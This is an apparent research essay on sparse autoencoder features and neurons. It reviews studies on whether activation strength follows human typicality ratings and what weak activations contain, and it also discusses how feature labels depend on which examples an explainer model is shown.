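Other studies have found that a single direction can follow a graded scale. One of the earliest, *Deep Neural Networks Predict Category Typicality Ratings for Images* (Lake, Zaremba and colleagues, 2015), compared people's ratings of how typical an image was of its category with an image classifier's scores for that category. The ratings correlated with both the classifier's final probabilities and its logits, the raw scores from which it computes those probabilities. A logit is normally a weighted sum of the numbers in the network's last hidden layer plus an offset, so it has the same form as the pre-activation of an SAE feature. But the classifier, unlike an SAE, learned its weights from labelled examples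 of each category.

In *ConceptScope*, Choi and Lim (2025) compared the strength of individual SAE features with CLIP's score for how well an image matches the name of a class. They trained an SAE on the internal states of CLIP's image model, which divides each image into small patches, and averaged each feature's strength over all the patches. For each class in six datasets of objects, textures, backgrounds, faces, emotions and actions, they chose the feature that best detected the class in a set of training images. They then made the comparison on the test images where that feature was active.

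The correlation between feature activations and CLIP's scores averaged 0.71, or 0.65 by rank. For objects, the dataset most like Rosch's categories, the rank correlation was 0.45. CLIP is also the model the SAE was trained on, and its scores are not human ratings, so the features could match them well and people's judgments poorly.

The correlations are also not between individual images. Choi and Lim sorted the images by strength, divided them into 100 groups and correlated the averages of the groups, which removes most of the variation between images. Suppose that 2,500 images have a correlation of only 0.2. Strength then explains 0.2² = 0.04 of the variance in the scores, and the remaining 0.96 is scatter. Averaging over groups of 25 reduces the scatter to 0.96/25 ≈ 0.038, so the correlation between group averages is about

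√(0.04 / (0.04 + 0.038)) ≈ 0.71

A correlation of 0.71 between groups is therefore compatible with a weak relationship between individual images.

Another problem is that averaging over patches makes a feature's strength depend on the object's size in the picture. If a chair fills half of one picture and an eighth of another, the feature will be about four times as strong on the first, even if the chairs are equally typical. Choi and Lim present the correlation as evidence that strength reflects how much a concept is present, which is closer to intensity than to typicality.

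Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, used human judgments, but of events instead of category members. They began with sets of matched sentences about, for example, chilling a drink with ice (probable), snow (improbable), fire (impossible) or yesterday (inconceivable). To find a direction that distinguishes two of these classes, they took the model's state at the full stop of each sentence and averaged the differences between matched pairs:

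v = average of (x₊ − x₋)

Here x₊ is the state for a sentence from one class, and x₋ is the state for its partner from the other class. Projecting a new sentence's state onto v gives a graded score.

Lepori and colleagues used the projections onto three such directions to predict how people would classify a sentence. For each sentence, they fitted a regression on the three projections to all the other sentences in the dataset. The table compares this method's predictions for Gemma 2 9B with those of a regression based on the probability the model assigns to each sentence. People had judged whether it was possible for someone to do what each sentence described.

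| Event | People who said it was possible | Predicted from the three directions | Predicted from sentence probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean a car | 100% | 99% | 70% |
| Clean a road | 97% | 94% | 62% |
| Clean a cloud | 5% | 9% | 57% |
| Stay awake for 5 hours | 100% | 94% | 59% |
| Stay awake for 5 days | 53% | 67% | 63% |
| Stay awake for 5 years | 5% | 25% | 60% |

People disagreed about staying awake for five days, and the directions gave it an intermediate prediction. Across three datasets, the directions generally predicted people's answers better than sentence probability, random directions or the directions along which the model's states vary most. Projections onto the direction from probable to improbable correlated well with people's ratings of how likely an event was.

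These results show that a single direction in a language model can follow a graded human judgment, so the near-zero correlations for whole sets of features leave open whether the strength of one well-chosen feature would follow typicality. However, the directions came from labelled sentences, not from an SAE, and the share of people who call an event possible resembles graded membership more than typicality.

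### A direct test

None of these studies correlates the strength of a single SAE feature with human typicality ratings. The materials for such a test are available, since Shani and colleagues have published the digitised ratings and there are public SAEs for several language models. The test could work as follows:

1. Take a category with many rated members, such as birds, and remove any item that people do not clearly accept as a member. Reverse Rosch's scale, on which 1 is the best score, so that higher numbers mean more typical.
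2. Divide the birds at random into two halves. Use the first half to find the feature that best separates birds from other things, such as fish and mammals, without looking at the typicality ratings.
3. Put each bird from the second half into the same 50 or so neutral sentences, with nothing before the bird's name to indicate its category. Record the feature's strength on the last token of the name and average it over the sentences.
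4. Compute the rank correlation between these averages and the human ratings.
5. Repeat the test for other categories and average the correlations, without pooling the items.

The first step has to remove the bat, which Rosch's 1973 study included among the birds. A feature that only detects membership could correlate positively with the typicality ratings because it activates less on the bat than on real birds. Its correlation across clear members alone should be near zero.

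The second step prevents a researcher from picking a feature because it happens to match the ratings. Among 1,000 unrelated features that all respond to 25 birds, the best match would correlate with the ratings at about 0.6 by chance, and among 131,000 at about 0.75.

Even for a feature chosen in advance, a correlation over 25 birds has to reach about 0.4 to be statistically significant. An average correlation over ten categories of that size has to reach only about 0.13. The test therefore needs several categories to detect a modest relationship.

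### How silent items affect the correlation

A feature may be inactive on some members of its category, and all of these then tie at zero. The effect is easiest to see with a small example. When there are no ties, the rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of items and d is the difference between an item's two ranks. The table uses Uyeda and Mandler's ratings of six birds, on which lower numbers mean more typical, and invented strengths for four features.

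| Bird | Human rating | Feature A | Feature B | Feature C | Feature D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dove | 2.04 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Robin | 2.16 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Eagle | 2.56 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Duck | 3.94 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Chicken | 4.32 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Vulture | 4.74 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Rank correlation** | | **0.89** | **0.88** | **0.37** | **0.65** |

Feature A is active on all six birds. Listed from most to least typical, the birds have human ranks 1 to 6 and feature ranks 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 and 6. The differences are −1, 1, 0, −1, 1 and 0. Their squares sum to 4, so the correlation is 1 − 24/210, or 0.89.

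Feature B has the same strengths, except that a higher threshold sets the duck, chicken and vulture to zero. These three tie for ranks 4, 5 and 6, so each gets the average rank, 5. The formula above is not exact when there are ties, so the ordinary correlation between the two lists of ranks should be used instead. It is 0.88, almost the same as before, even though the feature now gives half of the birds the same strength.

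Feature C is inactive only on the robin, which could happen if a separate "robin" feature had absorbed that case. The correlation drops to 0.37 because one of the most typical birds now has the lowest rank. Feature D responds only to the dove and is probably a "dove" feature, but its correlation is still 0.65. (The formula for untied ranks would give 0.71.) A feature that is inactive on all six birds has no rank correlation because its strengths do not vary.

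A study should therefore report both the correlation and the number of items on which the feature is inactive. It could also repeat the analysis with pre-activations, which usually differ between items even when the activations are all zero. This would restore the order of the duck, chicken and vulture for feature B. It might not help with feature C, because absorption also lowers the pre-activation. For such cases, the study could sum the contributions of all active features to the "birds" direction.

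### Frequency, token count and length

Even a high correlation could come from something other than typicality. People write about robins more often than about cassowaries, so a feature might respond more strongly to robins just because the model has had more training on the word. A partial correlation estimates how much of the relationship remains after allowing for this:

r(S, T given F) = (r(S, T) − r(S, F) × r(T, F)) / √((1 − r(S, F)²) × (1 − r(T, F)²))

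Here S is the feature's strength, T is the item's typicality, F is the logarithm of the word's frequency, and r is the rank correlation between two of them. If strength and typicality correlate at 0.5, and each correlates with frequency at 0.6, the partial correlation is (0.5 − 0.36)/(1 − 0.36), or 0.22, so controlling for frequency would remove more than half of the apparent effect.

The same formula can control for the number of tokens in a name. The names of rare birds tend to have more tokens, and the last token of a long name may be a fragment that the model has to combine with earlier ones. A simpler check is to repeat the test using only birds with single-token names, if there are enough of them.

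The length of the model's internal state vector also affects activation strength. To check for this, the study could replace each strength with the cosine between that vector and the feature's encoder weights. If the correlation with typicality disappeared, the original result would have come mainly from differences in length.

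## What weak and borderline activations contain

A test that compares robins with penguins uses inputs that a researcher has already identified as birds. But in ordinary text, most of a feature's activations are weak, and they may not come from members of the category. When a "birds" feature activates at 0.5, the activation could be one of four things.

| Kind of weak activation | Invented example for "birds" | Does it fit the typicality reading? |
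|---|---|---|
| Atypical member | A penguin | Yes |
| Related non-member | A bat | Partly |
| Unrelated second meaning | Recipes for jam | No |
| Interference | Sentences with no subject in common | No |

Only the penguin fully fits the typicality reading, because typicality ranks members of a category. The bat fits a looser version in which activation strength follows similarity to the typical bird, even for non-birds. Jam is unrelated to birds, so a feature that responds to both has two meanings.

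The four kinds describe what is in the input, not why the activation is weak. The "birds" feature and a machinery feature might both be weakly active on an ambiguous word such as "crane", even if cranes are typical birds.

Weak activations caused by interference are hard to tell apart from those that reflect a second meaning. Interference comes from overlap between directions, so it can have a consistent theme. If the "birds" direction overlaps with a direction for aircraft, the weak activations will often occur on text about aircraft, just as they would if aircraft were a second meaning. To tell which it is, a researcher would need to know whether later layers use the weak signal, or whether it is still there after retraining.

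### Arabic, DNA and Hebrew

Anthropic's 2023 study of a small language model was an early attempt to examine features at every strength. Bricken and colleagues picked features for kinds of text that a computer can recognise, such as Arabic script and DNA sequences. They then gave each piece of text s a score:

score = log( P(s | context) / P(s) )

P(s | context) is the probability of s in, for example, Arabic text, and P(s) is its probability in the training data as a whole. A positive score means that s is more common in Arabic than in general. Sorting activations by strength and checking their scores made it possible to measure a feature's specificity at each level.

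The Arabic feature's specificity drops from 98 per cent at high activation strengths to 25 per cent at the lowest, so three-quarters of its weakest activations are on something other than Arabic. Those activations are still informative about Arabic, because only 0.13 per cent of the training tokens are Arabic. A token that activates the feature at the lowest strengths is therefore about 190 times as likely to be Arabic as a randomly chosen token.

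Some weak activations that look like errors occur on real members of the category. The score for DNA counted only unbroken strings of the letters A, T, C and G. In a sample of cases where the feature's activation and the score did not match, all but two involved DNA, including sequences with a space in the middle, such as "TGG AGT". These are the closest examples in the study to atypical members. But the feature can also stay inactive on the first few tokens of a sequence, so its strength may partly reflect how much evidence of DNA the model has already processed.

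The Hebrew feature provides an example of related non-members, since it responds weakly to other languages, especially those with their own scripts.

There is also some evidence of interference. Bricken and colleagues trained a second language model on the same data from a different random starting point, then trained an SAE on that model. It had a matching Arabic feature, whose activations had a correlation of 0.91 with the first feature's. The second feature was more specific to Arabic at strengths between 0 and 1, so some of the first feature's non-Arabic activations were probably accidents of one language model or SAE rather than responses to something about Arabic.

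Few features can be checked by counting characters, so one of the researchers, Adam Jermyn, also scored examples by hand without knowing whether they came from features or neurons. He judged how well each of 412 ranges of activation, taken from 162 features and neurons, fitted an interpretation of the whole feature or neuron. The higher ranges fitted better than the lower ones. The sample is small and reflects one person's judgment, but the result agrees with the automatic scores.

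Bricken and colleagues suggest that a learned feature may lie at a slight angle to the correct direction. If the angle is 20 degrees, an amount of 10 in the correct direction produces an activation of 9.4, because the cosine of 20 degrees is 0.94. An amount of 10 in an unrelated, perpendicular direction towards which the feature leans produces an activation of 3.4. A weak activation could therefore mean that something unrelated is strongly present.

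### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

In 2024, Anthropic applied SAEs to Claude 3 Sonnet, a model that was then in commercial use. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, studied features for more abstract subjects, which a formula could not recognise. They had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well the text at each activation matched the feature's description, using about 1,000 activations per feature. They chose four features for being easy to interpret:

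- **The Golden Gate Bridge.** The strongest activations are almost all references to the bridge. Weaker ones include other tourist attractions, similar bridges and other monuments.
- **Brain sciences.** The feature responds to neuroscience books and courses, and also to cognitive science, psychology and related philosophy.
- **Transit infrastructure.** It activates strongly on trains, ferries, tunnels, bridges and even wormholes. Its weak activations include mechanical instructions about which through-holes to use for particular parts.
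- **Popular tourist attractions.** Examples include the Eiffel Tower, the Tower of Pisa and the Sistine Chapel.

Strong activations all matched the feature descriptions closely, but the match got worse as activation strength fell. Templeton and colleagues offer several possible reasons. Strength might represent the model's confidence that a concept is present, or the feature might respond strongly to central examples and weakly to related ideas. The SAE might also have failed to separate features cleanly, overlapping directions might interfere with each other, or the descriptions might be slightly wrong.

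The suggestion about central examples resembles a claim about typicality, but the example given for it, the Golden Gate Bridge feature's weak response to other San Francisco landmarks such as Alcatraz, may not show typicality. If the label "Golden Gate Bridge" is right, Alcatraz is related to the category but not a member of it. If the feature is really for San Francisco landmarks, Alcatraz is a member, and perhaps a less typical one. Whether a weak activation counts as an atypical member can therefore depend on the label, which usually comes from the strongest activations.

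Overlap could also explain this case. Templeton and colleagues found separate features for Alcatraz and the Presidio whose directions are close to that of the Golden Gate Bridge feature, so a text about Alcatraz could weakly activate the bridge feature through that similarity alone. Templeton and colleagues treat the through-holes as a generalisation of the core concept, presumably because a part passes through a hole as a train passes through a tunnel, but the through-holes might also be a second meaning.

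The blog post *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects to the name "Golden Gate Bridge feature". It argues that the feature is usually active on text that has nothing to do with the bridge, so naming features after their strongest examples creates a false sense of security. This is compatible with the feature's near-perfect specificity at high strengths, because weak activations are much more common than strong ones.

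When Templeton and colleagues fixed the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its maximum strength, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. This is the best-known evidence for the feature's name, but no text in their data activated the feature that strongly, so the result leaves open what an ordinary weak activation does.

### Birds, skis and dogs in an image classifier

The most detailed measurements of weak activations come from neurons, not SAE features. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, studied ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. They set one neuron at a time to zero and recorded how this changed the network's performance on 50,000 images. For each image, the neuron's impact is

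impact = (ΔAcc − ΔL) / 2

ΔAcc is the accuracy that the neuron adds on that image, as a share of the network's total accuracy. ΔL is the change in loss as a share of the total loss, where loss measures how wrong the network's predicted probabilities are. Oikarinen and Weng then ranked the images by how strongly they activated the neuron and added up the absolute impact for the top images.

| Images included, strongest first | Share of total impact, all layers | First layer | Last group of layers |
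|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03% | 0.26% | 0.05% | 0.32% |
| 0.2% | 1.5% | 0.3% | 2.0% |
| 2% | 10.2% | 2.7% | 13.6% |
| 10% | 31.4% | 12.4% | 39.4% |
| 50% | 77.5% | 55.2% | 84.6% |

If activation strength made no difference, each group's share of the total impact would equal its share of the images. The two shares are nearly equal in the first layer. Across all layers, an image in the top 0.2 per cent has about 7.6 times the average impact, but these images are so few that they account for only 1.5 per cent of the total. MILAN, an earlier labelling method, used only a neuron's 15 strongest images, which correspond to the first row of the table.

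These percentages do not carry over to SAE features. A ResNet-50 neuron responds at least weakly to most images, while most SAE features are active on less than 0.1 per cent of text. For such a feature, the top 0.2 per cent of inputs would include every activation, weak or strong, and so would account for all of the impact. A comparable study would have to rank only the non-zero activations.

The impacts are also added up without their sign, so a neuron that slightly helps the network on one image and slightly harms it on another adds to the total both times. The table shows that weak activations change the output, but some of those changes could be noise.

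Oikarinen and Weng divided each neuron's activation range into eight equal intervals and counted the image classes in each. Neuron 140, in the last group of layers, responds mostly to birds, but to different kinds at different strengths. This is the closest of their examples to a typicality gradient. The neuron's weak activations include birds, but Oikarinen and Weng did not compare the order of the birds with typicality ratings.

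Neuron 136 responds to snow and skiing when it is strongly active, and to dog-like animals when it is weakly active. A label based only on the images that activate it most strongly would leave out the dogs. Sled dogs may link the two roles, but the dog images that activate it weakly are not less typical examples of skiing.

### Describing a neuron as a weighted sum

Instead of choosing one concept, Oikarinen and Weng describe a neuron as a sum of several:

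s(x) = w₁P(c₁ | x) + w₂P(c₂ | x) + … + constant

Here s(x) is the predicted activation on image x, P(c | x) is the estimated probability that concept c is present in the image, and each w is a weight. They find the concepts and weights as follows:

1. Estimate P(c | x) for thousands of concepts and every image, either from existing labels or with SigLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image.
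2. Find weights that predict the neuron's activation across its whole range, with a penalty that pushes most of them to zero.
3. Build a short list by adding one concept at a time. At each step, try the ten remaining concepts with the highest weights and keep the one that improves the prediction most.
4. Stop at ten concepts, or earlier if the next one would raise the correlation by less than 0.02. Then refit the weights for the concepts on the list.

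For one neuron, this produced the description 2.45 × decapod crustacean + 1.30 × wind instrument + 0.47. A clear picture of a lobster should produce an activation of 2.92, a clear picture of a trumpet 1.77, and a picture of neither 0.47. A blurred shape with a 50 per cent chance of being a lobster should produce about 1.70, almost the same as the trumpet. So an activation of about 1.7 could mean either a doubtful case of the main concept or a clear case of the second one.

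The weighted sums predict activations better than single labels do. On ResNet-50, their predictions had an average correlation of 0.38 with the true activations, compared with 0.19 for the best earlier method and 0.09 for MILAN. The comparison slightly favours the new method, because the model that made the predictions was related to the one that helped choose the concepts. With an unrelated model, the correlation fell to 0.30, which was still the highest.

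A correlation of 0.38 leaves most of the variation unexplained. In a stricter test, Oikarinen and Weng replaced the neuron's activations with the predicted ones and measured how well this preserved the network's output. The weighted sums scored 0.07, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always using the neuron's average. They think that many neurons have no short description, and they suggest applying the method to SAE features, which may be easier to describe.

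The formula uses the probability that a concept is present, so a clear photograph of a robin and a clear photograph of a penguin get the same value for "bird". To predict a stronger response to the robin, the description has to include "robin" or some other narrower concept with its own weight. A weighted sum can therefore reproduce a typicality gradient only by listing the birds in it, and it does not explain their order.

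### Strong signals in a few tokens

Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025) later studied how much of a concept's signal is in its strongest activations, in *The SuperActivator Mechanism*. They mostly used concept vectors, which are directions that researchers derive from a model's states, often with labelled examples. A token's score is the dot product of its state with the vector. An SAE encoder does the same calculation but also includes an offset and a ReLU.

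Goldberg and colleagues compared tokens inside a concept, such as image patches showing a car, with tokens from inputs that did not contain the concept. They set a threshold at the score that only 2 per cent of the outside tokens exceeded, then measured the share of inside tokens above it. For one set of images labelled with objects and materials, this share rose through the layers but peaked at an average of only about 40 per cent. They conclude that most inside tokens remain largely indistinguishable from outside ones.

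That conclusion is stronger than the 40 per cent figure alone supports. If both sets of scores followed bell curves of equal width, an overlap of this size would put the average inside token 1.8 standard deviations above the average outside one, higher than about 96 per cent of outside tokens. The real scores do not fit bell curves this neatly, since a few tokens score far above the rest while many stay near the background. But a token's score can still carry information even if it does not beat 98 per cent of outside tokens.

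The labels probably account for some of the weak scores as well. In the text data, people labeled whole passages, for example as expressing joy. Some words in such a passage may carry little joy by themselves, so a low score on "the" would not make it an atypical case of joy.

Goldberg and colleagues explain the strong tail by attention, the operation through which a token's state takes in information from other tokens. They consider an attention head, one of the units that carry out this operation, that both looks for a concept and writes more of it into the state. If sᵢ is the concept score of token i, the head changes it to

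sᵢ′ = sᵢ + λ × Σⱼ αᵢⱼsⱼ

The weights αᵢⱼ add up to 1 for each token i and are proportional to exp(γsᵢsⱼ), where λ and γ are positive constants. Tokens with high scores give more weight to themselves and other high-scoring tokens, so they gain more.

Suppose one token scores 2, another scores 1 and eight score 0, with λ = 1 and γ = 0.5. After one step the scores are about 2.97, 1.57 and 0.30. The gap between the top two has grown from 1 to 1.39, and the gap between the second token and the rest from 1 to 1.27. Goldberg and colleagues prove that gaps always grow under these assumptions, and that gaps near the top grow faster when the scores, weighted by attention, have a long upper tail. With many repetitions, attention concentrates on the most extreme tokens and the relative differences among high-scoring tokens shrink again, but real models have too few layers to reach that point.

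This is another reason to be cautious about reading an activation score as typicality. If two patches of a bird picture start out slightly different, attention can widen the difference without making either patch a better example. Later layers could likewise have turned a small gap between a robin and a penguin into a large one.

Relying on the strongest tokens works well for detection. Goldberg and colleagues predicted that a concept was present if any token scored above a threshold. This method reached an F1 score of 0.83 on a standard set of photographs, compared with 0.69 for asking the model whether the concept was present. (F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of true cases detected, and its maximum is 1.) For most concepts, the threshold worked best when only the top 5 to 10 per cent of inside tokens exceeded it.

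SAE features were the exception, since detection with SAEs trained on CLIP and on Gemma worked about equally well whether the threshold admitted only the top few per cent of inside activations or many more. Goldberg and colleagues suggest that SAE training has already suppressed the weakest responses and shrunk the strong ones, leaving less contrast between strong and moderate activations. Their result does not justify discarding all but the strongest tenth of an SAE feature's activations.

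### Different concepts at different strengths

A feature that responds to two concepts may still activate at a different strength for each. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025) tested how well activation strength distinguishes concepts in Gemma 2 2B and a version of DeepSeek-R1. They compared each model's neurons with its SAE features, using texts sorted into classes such as news topics, emotions and parts of speech.

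One study listed the 80 units with the highest average activation for each class. For parts of speech, all four classes shared about 38 per cent of the units in Gemma's lists and about 18 per cent of those in the lists for an SAE with 16,000 features. A shared unit can still be easy to interpret if, for example, it activates at 9 on nouns and 2 on verbs, so the study also measured how much the distributions of activation strength differed between classes.

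Their measure is the Jensen–Shannon distance. For k classes with distributions f₁ to fₖ and average distribution M, it is

D = √( [H(M) − (H(f₁) + … + H(fₖ))/k] / log₂k )

H is entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is, in bits. D is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. Suppose a "birds" feature is active on both birds and bats, and that 80 per cent of its activations on birds are strong while 80 per cent of those on bats are weak. The average distribution is half strong and half weak, with an entropy of 1 bit, and the bird and bat distributions each have an entropy of about 0.72 bits. D is then √(1 − 0.72), or about 0.53. Recording only whether the feature was active would show no difference between birds and bats.

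On parts of speech, D averaged over all units rose from 0.34 for Gemma's neurons to 0.54 for the SAE with 16,000 features. On a dataset with 14 classes, it rose from 0.41 to 0.62. An SAE with 65,000 features did better still. But Fereidouni and colleagues set D to 1 for any unit whose activations all come from one class, so a rare feature that fires on a single news story would score 1. Large SAEs have many rare features, so some of the improvement may come from this rule rather than from features that separate classes by activation strength.

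Their second experiment is more informative about weak activations, because it tests what happens when a method treats them differently from strong ones. Fereidouni and colleagues tried to remove one class from the model's representation while leaving the others alone. Their method multiplies an activation of strength z by

1 − P(class | z)

where P(class | z) is the probability that an activation of that strength came from the unwanted class, if all classes are equally common. It leaves unusually high or low values for that class unchanged. To remove bats from the "birds" feature in the example, it would multiply weak activations by 0.2 and strong ones by 0.8, so most of the signal for birds would survive.

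This method, which takes activation strength into account, was more selective on SAE features than on neurons in 38 of 40 comparisons. Setting the relevant units to zero regardless of strength was more selective on SAE features in only 19 of 40. The different ranges of a feature's activation must therefore carry somewhat different information, and treating them alike loses some of it. But the classes were alternatives, such as sport and business, so the experiment is better evidence for second meanings and related non-members than for atypical members.

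### Whether weak activations can be ignored

Templeton and colleagues do not expect very weak activations to mean much and are not too concerned that these score poorly. They observe that rounding weak activations down to zero can improve specificity without adding much to the SAE's reconstruction error, and that the largest activations affect the model most. Whether this justifies ignoring the weak ones depends on how common they are, how much they affect the output and whether anyone can interpret them.

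Weak activations are common enough for their combined effect to matter. In the earlier example, a "birds" feature fires 1,000 times and 900 of its activations are below 2. If those 900 average 0.5 and the other 100 average 4, the weak activations add up to 450 and the strong ones to 400, so the weak ones supply more than half of the total. In a real feature, either group could contribute more. For the Arabic feature, Bricken and colleagues found that most of the total activation came from Arabic text.

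Weak activations look less important when measured by reconstruction error than by their share of total activation. Removing an activation of strength z adds roughly z² to the squared error. With 900 weak activations of 0.5 and 100 strong ones of 4, removing the weak ones would add 900 × 0.25 = 225, and removing the strong ones would add 100 × 16 = 1,600. The weak activations account for only 12 per cent of this added error, although they make up 53 per cent of the total activation. A small increase in reconstruction error is therefore poor evidence that weak activations do nothing.

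The effect on the model's output may be closer to the unsquared figure. In the one-layer model that Bricken and colleagues studied, a feature's effect on the logits is proportional to its strength, apart from a rescaling step. They acknowledge that there is no conclusive argument that this holds for larger models. When they removed the Arabic feature, the model got worse at predicting Arabic text where the feature had been strongest and, to a lesser extent, where it had been about half as strong. Most activations are well below half of the maximum.

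A stronger activation does not necessarily change the prediction more, even if it always changes the logits more. If the model's two leading candidates for the next word have logits of 5.1 and 5.0, a weak activation that adds 0.2 to the second reverses their order. A strong activation that adds 4 to a word already leading by 10 barely changes the prediction. Weak activations could therefore matter most when the leading candidates have similar logits.

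Researchers can measure such effects directly by removing activations. However, according to *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), in some models one component of the internal state is much larger than the rest, and the features whose removal has the largest effect are often those that reconstruct this component. Many of these features change when the SAE is retrained from a different random start. Accurate reconstruction of the large component can also hide substantial errors in everything else. Rankings of features or activations by effect should therefore treat that component separately.

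Weak activations are also harder to interpret. Jermyn's scores and those from Claude 3 Opus were both lower for weaker activations. Oikarinen and Weng cite a 2023 study by Roland Zimmermann and colleagues, which found that people can often understand a neuron's highest activations but quickly struggle with a wider range. But an activation can be important even if it is hard to interpret. The dogs in neuron 136 are easy to recognise once someone looks for them, and the oddly formatted DNA looked like an error only because the test was too narrow.

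Ignoring weak activations is reasonable for someone who wants to find clear references to the Golden Gate Bridge and can accept missing the rest. It is risky for anyone who wants to explain everything the feature does in the model. In a study of typicality, it would remove part of the evidence, because a threshold high enough to remove interference at 0.5 would also remove a penguin that activates "birds" at the same strength.

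## Labels written from the strongest examples

A feature's label can also fail to cover its weak activations when the explainer, the language model that writes the label, is given only the texts that activate the feature most strongly. Suppose the top 40 texts for a "birds" feature are about robins, wrens, sparrows and thrushes. "Songbirds" is a good description of what these texts share, but they don't show whether the feature also responds to penguins.

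Someone who had seen only songbirds would have the same difficulty defining "bird". They might decide that birds are small, sing and perch in trees, since this is true of every bird they had seen.

If a feature's top 40 examples are all songbirds, the explainer can't safely rule out the label "birds". If songbirds activate the feature most strongly, they will fill the top 40 even if the feature fires on every kind of bird, so the examples fit both labels equally well. The explainer could safely rule out "birds" if 40 randomly sampled examples were all songbirds. If half of the feature's activations were on songbirds and half on other birds, the chance of drawing such a sample would be (1/2)⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion.

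The problem is worst if activation strength tracks typicality. A feature would then activate most strongly on typical members, which in Rosch and Mervis's data shared many attributes that the least typical members lacked. The explainer's examples would share many attributes, but most of those attributes would not apply to the whole category.

An explainer given examples from the whole range of activation strengths may instead write a label that is too vague. Rosch and Mervis found hardly any attributes that applied to every member of a category, so 40 varied texts may have only something vague in common.

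Paulo and colleagues make a compromise less likely by asking the explainer for a concise description and telling it not to list possible interpretations. The explainer does receive the activation strengths, so it could write "songbirds and, more weakly, other birds". Cunningham and colleagues obtained a label of this kind, for the number 5 with "moderate to low activation for personal names and some nouns". But their explainer received only extracts from the top of the range, which included weak tokens only if they happened to be near strong ones.

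Both ways of choosing examples are still in use. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026), a study of image models, reports results for text labels based on the strongest examples. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* gives the explainer up to ten of the strongest examples and five from each quarter of the non-zero activations.

### The sampling experiment

Paulo and colleagues measured how much the choice of examples matters. They used over 500 features from SAEs trained on Gemma 2 9B and gave the explainer 40 examples of each. The examples were the strongest ones in the first condition, a random sample of all activations in the second, and a fixed number from each part of the activation range in the third. They tested every label on 100 activating texts, ten from each decile, and 100 non-activating texts. The table gives the median scores.

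| Examples shown to the explainer | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest only | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Random draw from all activations | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Fixed number from each part of the range | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| None (a random label) | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

The embedding score uses a small embedding model to measure how close each text is to the label. The score is the probability that a random activating text is closer than a random non-activating one. Labels from the strongest examples scored highest, perhaps because a short label about food resembles texts about food more than a label about grammar resembles any particular text.

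The results by decile explain the differences in fuzzing and detection. Labels written from the strongest examples were better at excluding non-activating texts, but they missed more of the activating texts outside the top of the range, especially in the lowest deciles. Labels written from the whole range were also less accurate on weak activations than on strong ones, but the drop was smaller.

Using only the strongest examples lowers fuzzing scores slightly on average. The middle half of the scores runs from 0.64 to 0.83 for labels written from the strongest examples and from 0.69 to 0.87 for labels written from examples in each part of the activation range, so the two overlap heavily. In a separate comparison, cutting the number of examples from 40 to 10 lowered the median fuzzing score from 0.76 to 0.73, about as much as using only the strongest examples did.

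The choice of examples can matter much more for individual features, and either choice can produce the better label. One feature's strongest examples led to a label about physical, chemical or digital buffers, meaning things that separate or protect. Examples from the whole activation range led to a label that also included the words "buff" and "buffs" and the television character Buffy. The wider label raised the fuzzing score from 0.80 to 0.95 and the detection score from 0.74 to 0.93.

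The weak activations in this case come from outside the category, rather than from atypical members of it, since Buffy is not a buffer. The feature seems to respond partly to spelling, which the explainer could not have guessed from texts that were all about buffers.

For another feature, the label written from random examples was the worse one. From the strongest examples, the explainer wrote a label about food, leftovers and the pleasure of eating, which scored 0.89 on both fuzzing and detection. From random examples, it wrote that the active tokens often come before or after prepositions, articles and words for possession or quantity. That describes a large share of English text, and the label scored only 0.57 on fuzzing and 0.54 on detection, little better than a random label.

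Some weak activations come from interference and have no subject in common, so no short label could cover them. A low score in the bottom decile therefore doesn't always mean that the explainer wrote a bad label. Comparing two labels for the same feature is more informative, because both are tested on the same activations. If the wider label covers more of them without also matching more inactive texts, the narrower label left out something that could have been put into words.

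### A narrow label against a broad one

Suppose that the "birds" feature has two candidate labels. The narrow one, "songbirds", covers 95 per cent of the activating texts in the top decile, 85 per cent in the next, and so on down to 5 per cent in the lowest. Its average coverage is

(95 + 85 + 75 + 65 + 55 + 45 + 35 + 25 + 15 + 5) / 10 = 50 per cent

The broad label, "animals and the outdoors", covers 98 per cent of the texts in every decile, but it also accepts 40 per cent of inactive texts. The narrow label accepts only 2 per cent of them. Over the whole range, balanced accuracy is therefore

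- (0.50 + 0.98) / 2 = 0.74 for the narrow label
- (0.98 + 0.60) / 2 = 0.79 for the broad label

If the activating texts all came from the top decile, the narrow label would score (0.95 + 0.98) / 2, or about 0.97, and the broad label would still score 0.79. Which label scores higher therefore depends on the choice of test texts.

The broad label's score of 0.79 does not justify adopting it. The label would still outscore the narrow one even if it accepted 49 per cent of inactive texts, and a description that fits half of all text gives little information about a feature. The narrow label's 0.97 is no better a guide, because the test behind it leaves out nine-tenths of the activations.

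Other measures do not settle the matter either, because they depend on how common the activating texts are. In a test with equal numbers of activating and inactive texts, the F1 score, which combines precision with coverage, is 0.66 for the narrow label and 0.82 for the broad one. Now suppose that the feature fires on one text in a thousand, as a real feature might. Among a million texts, the labels would produce these results:

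| | Narrow label | Broad label |
|---|---|---|
| Activating texts it covers (out of 1,000) | 500 | 980 |
| Inactive texts it accepts | 19,980 | 399,600 |
| Share of accepted texts that activate the feature | 2.4% | 0.2% |
| F1 | 0.047 | 0.005 |

The narrow label now has a much higher F1 score, although neither the labels nor the feature has changed. It is more useful for finding texts that activate the feature, but it is misleading for half of the activations if someone wants to know what else the feature might respond to. The broad label is too vague to help with that.

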